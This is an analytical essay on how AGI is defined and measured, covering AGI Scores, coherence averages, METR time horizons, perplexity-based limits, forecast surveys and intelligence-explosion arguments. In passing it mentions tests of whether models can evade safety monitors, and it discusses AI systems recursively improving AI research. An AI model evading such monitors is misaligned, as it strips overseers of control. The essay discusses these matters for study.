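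*Defining Intelligence* proposes that AGI should mean the variance that AI systems' performances share. This matches the way psychologists use "general intelligence", since the positive manifold includes people at every level of ability. But shared variance is a property of a group of systems, so the definition can't be used to judge whether a single model, such as GPT-6 Astra, is generally intelligent.

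A strong general factor also doesn't show that each model's performance comes from a single ability. Several companies might each sell a bundle of three separate programs, for chess, translation and tax returns. If only the richer companies can afford good versions of all three, the programs' quality will correlate strongly across companies. But improving the chess program in one bundle wouldn't improve its translator. Even a perfect correlation across models can't rule out that the abilities inside each model are separate in the same way.

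To find out whether one model's abilities depend on each other, researchers have to change something in that model. Majumdar's test of transfer gives one copy of a model extra practice. If a single ability underlies all the others, practice that improves it should improve performance on many kinds of tasks. Researchers can also disable part of the network and see which abilities get worse. Psychologists can rarely do anything comparable to people, which is one reason the argument about g has lasted so long.

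The little evidence of this kind so far suggests that different tasks share some components. For example, Llama-3.1-8B uses the same group of neurons for both sums and calendar questions. That fits Thomson's model or process overlap better than a single general ability, since several tasks use the same component and many others presumably don't. But one group of neurons in one small model is far too little evidence to settle how the largest models work.

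Epoch AI suggests an easier test that doesn't require access to a model's internal workings. Researchers would find a benchmark for an unusual task that no developer has trained for, and see whether models' scores on it correlate with their general capability. If they did, it would be harder to argue that developers had improved each ability separately, because nobody had worked on this one. But outsiders don't know what a model saw in training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. The unusual tests that people hear about may therefore make models look less general than they are.

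## From a profile of abilities to a single score

Even if no general factor underlies a system's abilities, an evaluator can test each ability separately and combine the results into one number. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) does this, using a well-educated adult as its standard for AGI. A system can earn up to 10 points in each of ten domains, and the total is its AGI Score, where 100% means AGI. The domains come from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of factor analyses.

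| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
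| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognize a shape after rotating it mentally | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech; repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal; scan a page for a word | 3 | 3 |
| **AGI Score** | | **27%** | **57%** |

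In August 2026 the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5's profile is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. For example, GPT-5 scored zero for adaptation, the part of on-the-spot reasoning that involves inferring an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-6 Astra evidently does this well in the games of ARC-AGI-3. In mathematics, however, the score can't go up, because GPT-5 already had all 10 points. Since the standard is an educated adult, a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis gets no more points than one that is good at school calculus.

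No sample of adults took the tests, so the scores don't show what a typical graduate would score. Hendrycks and his co-authors say that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything on the list, which takes more than a degree. A graduate with a poor memory and no sense of rhythm would also score below 100%.

The total also depends on the choice of weights. Each domain counts equally because the framework prioritizes breadth, but within the domains, moving a mouse pointer quickly is worth 1 point and calculus is worth 2. GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, though, so its total would be higher under any weights.

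The AGI Score is ordinal at best, so scores of 27% and 57% don't show that GPT-5 is about twice as intelligent as GPT-4. An ordinal scale only puts things in order, like places in a race. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal steps mean equal differences. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, because every available measure may stretch some parts of the range and squeeze others. Even the order of two systems' AGI Scores can depend on how the abilities are weighted, when each system is better at something.

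### Whether one ability can make up for another

Adding up points assumes that a strength in one domain cancels an equal weakness in another. But Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a mind to an engine whose power depends on its worst part, and warn that a system that scored 90% but had no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

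*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) instead changes how the scores are averaged. Suppose a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another. The arithmetic mean is 50%, the same as for a system that scores 50% on both. The geometric mean, which is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1, is only 30%. The harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and inverts the result, is 18%. All three means are 50% for the balanced system, so they differ only in how much they penalize imbalance.

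For GPT-5, the arithmetic mean of the ten domains is 57%, but the geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is zero because GPT-5 scores zero on long-term memory storage. Without that domain, the arithmetic mean would be about 63% and the geometric mean about 58%, so unevenness among the other nine domains lowers the score by only about five points.

Fourati's measure covers the whole range between these averages:

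M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. M is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The coherence score is the average height of the curve between p = −1 and p = 1. Fourati gets 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. (He starts from an arithmetic mean of 58% for GPT-5, a point above the published total, which makes little difference.)

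A zero score would make half of this curve useless, so Fourati replaces it with 0.000001, where 1 is full marks. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the true value is zero. The reported figure is above zero only because of the substitution, which contributes a factor of about 0.25, the tenth root of 0.000001. If he had used 0.01 instead, the result would have been about 39%.

The coherence score has the same weakness. If GPT-5 had scored 1% for memory storage instead of 0%, its AGI Score would have risen by 0.1 points and its coherence score by about 12 points. No memory test is precise enough to justify that 12-point difference.

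Fourati also argues that his scores are closer to results on difficult benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 got between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to his score of 24% than to 58%, and GPT-4 got about 6% on a set of hard reasoning problems, close to his score of 7%. But he used a different benchmark for each model, and there is no reason why the percentage of puzzles a model solves should match a percentage of human abilities. GPT-6.2 has since reached 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but that alone doesn't mean its cognitive profile is 96% complete.

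The appropriate average depends on how tasks use the abilities. If a help desk receives ten kinds of question equally often, and each kind draws on a different ability, the arithmetic mean is the share of questions the system answers correctly. If every job needs all ten abilities, a system that scores zero on one of them can't do any of the jobs. Real work is somewhere between these two cases, and differs from job to job.

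Fourati argues for a strict average on the grounds that human abilities depend on one another, as reasoning depends on working memory. Some abilities do depend on others, but the positive manifold, which he cites as support, doesn't show such dependence. People can also have general intelligence despite large gaps in their abilities. A mathematician deaf from birth might score zero for auditory processing, and the geometric mean would then put her general intelligence at zero.

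The result also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. GPT-5 got 6 of the 10 auditory points, mostly for transcribing speech. Fourati recalculated that domain as a geometric mean of its five parts, so a zero in any one part would bring the domain score close to zero. GPT-5's score fell that far because it got no points for rhythm, musical judgment or telling apart the sounds within words.

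Systems can also use strengths to make up for weaknesses, which *A Definition of AGI* calls "capability contortions". A model without lasting memory can reread a long record of earlier work, and a model that misremembers facts can look them up. The paper argues that these workarounds hide the gaps, and that rereading takes too much computation when a task needs weeks of accumulated context. It may be right about the computation, but people with bad memories keep diaries, and their colleagues don't usually think the diaries hide the weakness. Whether a model should still score zero for memory storage therefore depends on whether its record of earlier work counts as part of the system being tested.

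### Ten faculties on a human scale

Burnell and colleagues, whose framework Google DeepMind published in March 2026, keep the abilities apart. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. They add problem solving and social cognition, which draw on several of the others at once. Their protocol has three stages:

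1. Testers give the system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty, in different formats and at different levels of difficulty. An independent party checks the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools.
3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of the people the system outperforms, and estimate how uncertain that figure is.

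Burnell and colleagues hope that a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school will cover both the full range of human ability and the knowledge and skills that people usually develop through education. A comparison with real people, such as "better than 70% of adults at planning", is also easier to interpret than a percentage of an ideal adult, because the meaning of 7 points out of 10 for reasoning depends on what the evaluators put in the test.

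Percentiles form an ordinal scale, so equal differences in percentile don't necessarily reflect equal differences in performance. Moving from the 50th percentile to the 60th may take a small improvement, since many people score near the middle, while moving from the 98th to the 99th may take a large one. Once a system beats everyone in the sample, its percentile can't rise. But percentiles do allow comparisons between faculties, even when the tests use different units. A system at the 90th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for social cognition is uneven by human standards.

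Burnell and colleagues describe a system that is above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample, but far fewer than half of people meet that standard. If people's scores on the ten faculties follow bell curves and correlate with one another at 0.5, which is roughly the usual figure for human tests, only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. If the scores were unrelated, it would be one in 1,024.

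Burnell and colleagues also hold that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. Applied strictly, with the median as the standard, this is the harshest way to combine scores, because only the lowest one counts, and most people would fail. The claim is more reasonable as a warning about severe weaknesses. Elsewhere, they accept that a system may not need every human sense to behave intelligently.

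Burnell and colleagues chose to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how a product's parts work, the parts may be hard to separate, and people will use the product as a whole. But tools can change what a test measures. If a system can search the web during a history quiz, the quiz tests its searching rather than its memory. Burnell and colleagues want the human participants to have the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but then the quiz doesn't measure human memory either. Testers would need to decide which tools each task can allow and still measure the intended ability. Millière and Rathkopf similarly ask whether an aid replaces the ability that a test is supposed to reveal.

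So far, the framework is mainly a plan, and the profiles that Burnell and colleagues published describe imaginary systems. When Burnell and Kelly announced the framework, they identified learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition as the faculties with the largest gaps in testing, and announced $200,000 in prizes for new tests. Many disputes about current systems concern these faculties, such as the dispute over whether a model can recognize when its evidence is weak.

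### METR's time horizon

A measure can also be useful without claiming to capture intelligence. METR's time horizon describes how long the tasks are that a model can do, with the length set by how long they take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers time people with the relevant expertise, give the same tasks to the model, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

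P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

- t: how long the task takes a person.
- h: the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.
- b: how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The hours in a time horizon measure how long a task takes a person. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, discusses Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model may finish a task of that length much faster than a person would, or fail it within minutes.

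A model can also succeed at tasks longer than its horizon. Huxiu's figures for GPT-6 Astra were twelve hours at 50% success and about 70 minutes at 80%. A curve through those two points has a b of about 0.6, and gives Astra roughly a one-in-three chance on a task that takes a person forty hours. That may be useful to someone who can check the results and try again. But someone who needs the work to be right the first time may not trust the model even with an hour-long task.

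Time is measured on a ratio scale, so one model's horizon can meaningfully be described as twice another's. The tasks that the first model completes with a 50% success rate take people twice as long as those the second completes at the same rate. This doesn't show that the first model is twice as able, because nobody knows whether going from a horizon of one hour to two takes as much improvement as going from ten to twenty.

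The great advantage of the horizon is that it can measure both weak and strong models. An ordinary benchmark hard enough to test a strong model is usually far too hard for a weak one. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that METR could put GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, on the same graph as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

In November 2026, METR's Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon had been about an hour in March 2025. Growing from 1 hour to 27 in twenty months takes a doubling every 4.2 months, which doesn't quite match the reported rate. The change of tasks may partly explain the difference. METR could hardly have avoided that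 change because, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, too short to measure a model that can do a day's work. Comparisons are safest between models that did the same tasks with similar harnesses.

*Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* argues that METR's short tasks tend to be easy ones, such as a web search, while the long ones also require specialist knowledge of programming and machine learning. The time horizon therefore mixes the ability to keep going with knowledge and problem-solving skill, although its name suggests that length is what makes the tasks hard. This may not matter much to someone who wants to know what work a model can take over, since long jobs in real life are often more specialized too. It matters more to someone who wants to know why a model fails, because a low horizon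 doesn't show whether the model lost track of its task or never knew enough to do it.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes a broader inference from the graph, that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The tasks mostly involve software, and Transformer considers them unrealistic. A model's time horizon may be much shorter or much longer in other kinds of work. A pocket calculator, for example, can do a week's worth of human arithmetic in seconds, so it has a very long time horizon for arithmetic and none for anything else. Reports of a time horizon therefore need to state which kind of task it covers.

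### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that needs no tasks. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. As Kaplan (2026) describes the plan in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its AI.

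To calculate perplexity, researchers take text that the model didn't see in training and record the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is its reciprocal, 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss, and measures it on its own source code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond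 to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1.

Pachocki chooses perplexity because a good predictor is also a good compressor. A program can store likely text in fewer bits than unlikely text, so a model that predicts well can shrink a file further. To do that across a huge range of text, it has to learn the regularities behind the words. Pachocki thinks most other techniques in modern AI only make use of the intelligence that comes from this process.

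Perplexity is based on a geometric mean, so a single zero can determine the whole score, as with the geometric mean of GPT-5's abilities. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (2026) gives the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A company that wanted to stay within a limit might find subtler ways to make its model's perplexity look worse.

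Loss measures prediction very precisely. A drop from 0.91 to 0.76 saves the same number of bits per token for any model, provided that the text and the tokens stay the same. If either changes, the losses can't be compared directly. For example, a total loss of 12 on a passage averages 1.0 per token if a developer splits the passage into 12 tokens, but 0.8 if another developer splits it into 15, even though the predictions are equally good. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) raises the concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for this kind of change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

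Researchers can fix that problem if they divide the total loss by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens, but they still need to test the models on the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, not their heights.

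Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has a more basic objection. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, before reinforcement learning, in which it practises solving problems and writing code. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.90, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.88, but scores only 137. Perplexity therefore doesn't reliably rank finished models, and a limit based on loss alone could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Kaplan thinks a low loss indicates that a model will have at least a certain level of capability, but a high loss doesn't show that it will fall short of that level.

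Ivanov estimated how much this matters, using 19 openly available reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026. He measured their perplexity on the same texts, adjusting for differences in how they divide text into tokens, and compared it with their scores on Epoch AI's index. Among models with equal perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, 95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued if perplexity had stayed the same. He doesn't know whether this holds for the leading companies' private models, which the companies might improve faster by other means if a limit on perplexity forced them to.

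His percentage also depends on a point representing the same gain in capability everywhere on the index. If the index stretches some parts of the range, as Lewis suspects, the ratio between two rates of progress could change. The choice of units doesn't affect that ratio. Epoch AI's *Capabilities index* puts the best models' yearly gain at about 0.6 units, while Ivanov quotes an Epoch figure of 16.6 points, presumably because the two use different units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit.

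It is just as hard to say how much a given drop in loss matters. Some text, such as a name a programmer picked on a whim, is impossible to predict, so the loss can never reach zero. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code is 0.60, a model going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of its avoidable error, but if the lowest possible loss is 0.30, it removes only about a sixth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the thezvi post, complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

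Kaplan still calls loss an excellent research tool, since it helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. Faisal reports that Kaplan would replace loss with three measures for setting limits: an index of the finished model's capabilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A model could be well within the limit on one measure and over it on another, so the companies would have to agree on a limit for each.

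## What the distinctions do to forecasts

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on how it is defined. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an Anthropic survey in which 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expected it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. The two answers are compatible, because a discovery takes great depth in one field and most jobs take a range of abilities, often including manual ones. But someone who treats a Nobel-level discovery as the mark of AGI will conclude that a large minority of the public expects AGI by 2030, while someone who looks at whole jobs will conclude that hardly anyone does.

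### What forecasters are predicting

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organization RAND, list eight definitions that forecasters use. Some are familiar, such as OpenAI's economic standard and parity with a well-educated adult. Others include:

- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI): a system that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.
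- Recursive self-improvement: a system that can do all or nearly all of the research and development behind AI.
- Transformative AI: AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.

Transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world, so either it or general intelligence could exist without the other. A generally intelligent system would have no such effect if its developer never released it, and a collection of narrow systems might transform the economy even if none of them were generally intelligent.

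Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes society. American factories became much more productive two to four decades after they first adopted electricity. AI may spread faster, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

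### Every task and every occupation

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found that wording alone can change a forecast by decades. Some participants estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided AI could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The median year for a 50% chance was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labor.

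Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. The survey's definition doesn't support that, because it concerns only whether people could build the machines. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a surgeon's or a judge's whole job, including the awkward parts, while "task" suggests something short and well defined.

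Compared with the previous year's survey, the date for tasks had moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. Both changes were smaller than the gap between the two wordings. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers and giving a range, with a 20% chance that full automation is feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range conveys the uncertainty better than either median, but pooling treats the answers as estimates of a single event, and the respondents evidently didn't think the two wordings described the same event.

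### Live questions with different criteria

Forecasting sites have to specify what would count as AGI because someone eventually has to decide how the question resolved. On Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) sets a fairly low bar. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* sets a higher one, with four conditions that include general robotic abilities and passing a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it as a machine. *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, copies those criteria.

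*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts TED-AI and an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches the earlier milestone roughly when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

| What has to happen | Who made the forecast, and when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, October 2025 | October 2027 |
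| General AI | Metaculus users, October 2025 | June 2033 |
| General AI | Metaculus users, December 2026 | April 2030 |
| General AI, same criteria | Manifold users, April 2026 | 2036 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027 |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% chance before 2028 |

In October 2025, Metaculus users put the two milestones more than five years apart, a gap that reflects their different criteria. The forecast for the general question then moved three years earlier in little more than a year. Its criteria stayed the same, so that change reflects new expectations.

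Manifold's date is later partly because it is a mean, while Metaculus's is a median. A few very late possibilities raise a mean much more than a median. If someone thinks there is a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2055, their median is 2030 and their mean is 2040.

Some forecasters disagree even when they use the same definition. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, uses Lifland and colleagues' definition of a Superhuman AI Researcher and puts the chance of one in 2027 somewhat below 50%, whereas they consider it likely. We can eventually see whose forecast was closer. Lifland and colleagues' TED-AI forecast is harder to compare with the Metaculus date. TED-AI demands much more intellectual ability but doesn't require a robot, so someone could expect TED-AI in 2027 and still think 2030 is about right for the Metaculus question.

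People may also reject a result even when the criteria are precise. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the first system to meet the general criteria will fall short of what the question's author would call AGI. Its traders put the chance at 76%. With only seven traders, that figure is weak evidence, but something similar happened with chess, which many people stopped accepting as a test of intelligence once computers played it well.

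### Harth's two capabilities

In February 2025 Rafael Harth argued on the forum LessWrong that intelligence is better modelled as two capabilities, generating thoughts and assessing them. A novelist, for example, has to think of sentences and notice which ones are bad. Harth thought that language models had become superhuman at generating thoughts within a few years but were still poor at assessing them. Because he thought benchmarks mostly measure generation, he didn't take rising scores as a sign that AGI was near, and he considered AGI within ten years unlikely.

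If a system has an 80% chance of coming up with the right idea and, when it does, a 50% chance of recognizing it, it succeeds 40% of the time. If it always came up with the right idea, its success rate would rise only to 50%.

Assessment matters most in sequential reasoning, where one unnoticed mistake can ruin every later step. Harth distinguished three types of sequential reasoning, and the debate that followed was mostly about two of them. He put mathematics problems and essentially all benchmarks in the easiest type. The other type includes building concepts on top of other concepts, as when someone learns addition, then multiplication, then modular arithmetic. Harth thought this type might be fundamentally harder, but that progress on the easiest type would still give some indication of progress on it.

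He expected difficulty to grow exponentially with the length of an argument. Models might then learn to reliably do one more step every few months, so the length of the tasks they could manage would grow, but not exponentially. A naive extrapolation of recent progress gave him about 15 years.

Commenters extrapolated task length instead. One estimated that models could do software tasks that take a person an hour, and expected that length to double every four to six months. Harth thought 15 minutes was more realistic than an hour. Others argued that once companies recognized assessment as the obstacle, they would spend heavily on it and improve it like any other ability. Harth replied that the brain seems to have a lot of specialized machinery for assessment, but a commenter thought most of the cortex works in much the same way.

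The extrapolation has done much better than Harth's prediction. An hour in February 2025 becomes about 11 hours by November 2026 if it doubles every six months, and 38 hours if it doubles every four. METR's figure that month was up to 27 hours. On Harth's account, each doubling should have taken longer than the last, but the doublings came faster. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and METR's latest estimate is about 110. METR changed its tasks along the way, so the last comparison is rough, but there is no sign of the slowdown Harth predicted. The long proofs of late 2026 are also evidence against it, so Harth was wrong about long chains of reasoning, at least for problems with checkable answers.

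They are weaker evidence about assessment, because other software often did part of it. Lean rejects invalid steps, and a program's tests reject faulty code. Neither can judge which half-finished idea is worth another day's work, so the models must do some assessment themselves. Where such software can't check the work, as with the evaluations that models designed for METR, the results look more like what Harth described.

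Harth's claim about building up new concepts is still untested. One commenter who shared his doubts argued that people had built up the concepts of mathematics and given them to the models. The quasi-Riemann proof doesn't refute this, since it connected concepts that mathematicians already had. A real test would require AI systems to develop a field's basic concepts themselves.

Harth's ten years also run until 2035. Another commenter complained at the time that Harth hadn't specified which tasks AI would remain bad at. Without such a list, a defender of the model can reclassify every AI success as the easy type of reasoning, and nobody can show that the forecast was wrong until the ten years are up. Even then, people could argue over whether AGI had arrived.

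### Runaway growth and the measurement of intelligence

Some forecasts of very rapid progress depend on an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. David Chalmers gave a careful version of the argument in 2010:

1. People will build AI that is at least as intelligent as they are.
2. AI that is more intelligent than people will follow.
3. Such a system can design a successor that exceeds it by at least the same proportion, and so can each successor.
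4. After enough generations, the result will be far more intelligent than any person.

The third step assumes that a proportional gain in intelligence brings a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. That makes sense only if ratios between levels of intelligence are meaningful. Suppose four generations of systems score 100, 110, 121 and 133.1, which would make each 10% more intelligent than the last. The base-10 logarithms of these scores are 2.00, 2.04, 2.08 and 2.12. They put the systems in the same order, but each gain is about 2%, and the percentages shrink with each generation. If a test only ranks systems, neither set of percentages is more correct than the other.

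The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth would keep accelerating even if intelligence could be measured properly. He argues that good ideas get harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones, and that one slow step, such as running experiments, can hold up all the others. He also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance.

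That last argument also depends on the choice of scale. In chess, a player with a lead of 400 rating points is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with a lead of 800 about a hundred. If a program gains 400 rating points every decade, its rating rises steadily, while the ratio of its expected score to a fixed opponent's grows about tenfold each decade. Thorstad's arguments about ideas and slow steps don't depend on the scale in this way, because they concern how much work further progress takes.

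Supporters of the explosion argument can reply that they don't need a measure of intelligence. Chalmers noted that the argument works for any ability, provided that systems with more of it can build successors with still more, and that it is linked to the other abilities people care about. Research output is an obvious candidate. Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They conclude that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. This proportion is meaningful because it compares lengths of time, with 17 months of progress taking 10 months at the faster rate.

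Whether growth runs away then depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose that doubling the speed of research takes 12 months at first:

- If each further doubling takes the same amount of work, it needs half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3. The total never exceeds two years, so growth runs away until something else limits it.
- If each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, every one needs 12 months, and growth is exponential but no faster.
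- If each takes three times as much work, they need 12, 18 and 27 months, and growth slows down.

Thorstad's objection now becomes a question about which case is closest to reality, and researchers can collect evidence to answer it. There is little evidence so far. METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall speed-up were anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that much of the speed-up comes from more computing power for experiments, which would mean that AI caused less of it. The earlier measurement problem can also apply here, because an index of progress that stretches the recent part of the range would exaggerate the speed-up.

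Tadepalli's main objection is that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. A Superhuman AI Researcher might still lack the data it needs to master work in other fields, and collecting that data could take a long time. Mowshowitz, by contrast, expects such a system to build TED-AI quickly. The narrower argument avoids having to measure intelligence, but to reach a conclusion about general intelligence, it also needs the premise that better AI research soon produces systems that are better at nearly everything. Neither the speed of AI research nor the correlations between benchmarks can establish this claim about transfer.

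### Scoring the forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public greatly underestimated the pace of progress. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen.

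| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI assistance | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
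| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median AI researcher in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters, but he still expected models to score only 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they passed that score a year early. He attributes his mistakes to assuming that progress would partly fall back to its slower rate from before 2024, and to not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%.

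Most of these errors come from one unexpectedly fast trend, so they aren't independent. They show that forecasters missed that trend, not that they will always underestimate the pace of progress. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. In the RAND review's terms, people underestimated how fast capabilities would appear but not how fast society would change.

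Progress can be ahead of even a detailed forecast on one measure and behind it on another. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on them was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories had already given 75%. Yet in November, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Revenue was also ahead. In September 2026, Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company.

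Anyone can score a forecast about a benchmark because the tasks, the scoring rule and the date are all fixed. But results can vary with the choice of tasks, which is presumably why Todd says a model had reached three hours by April, while Huxiu gives 70 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, a later model.

AGI forecasts usually leave all of these questions open, and a good benchmark trend doesn't answer them. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had used METR's time horizon to predict when a company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they concede that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to that point, or whether any finite one does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up the engineers' work, which is closer to the event they want to predict.

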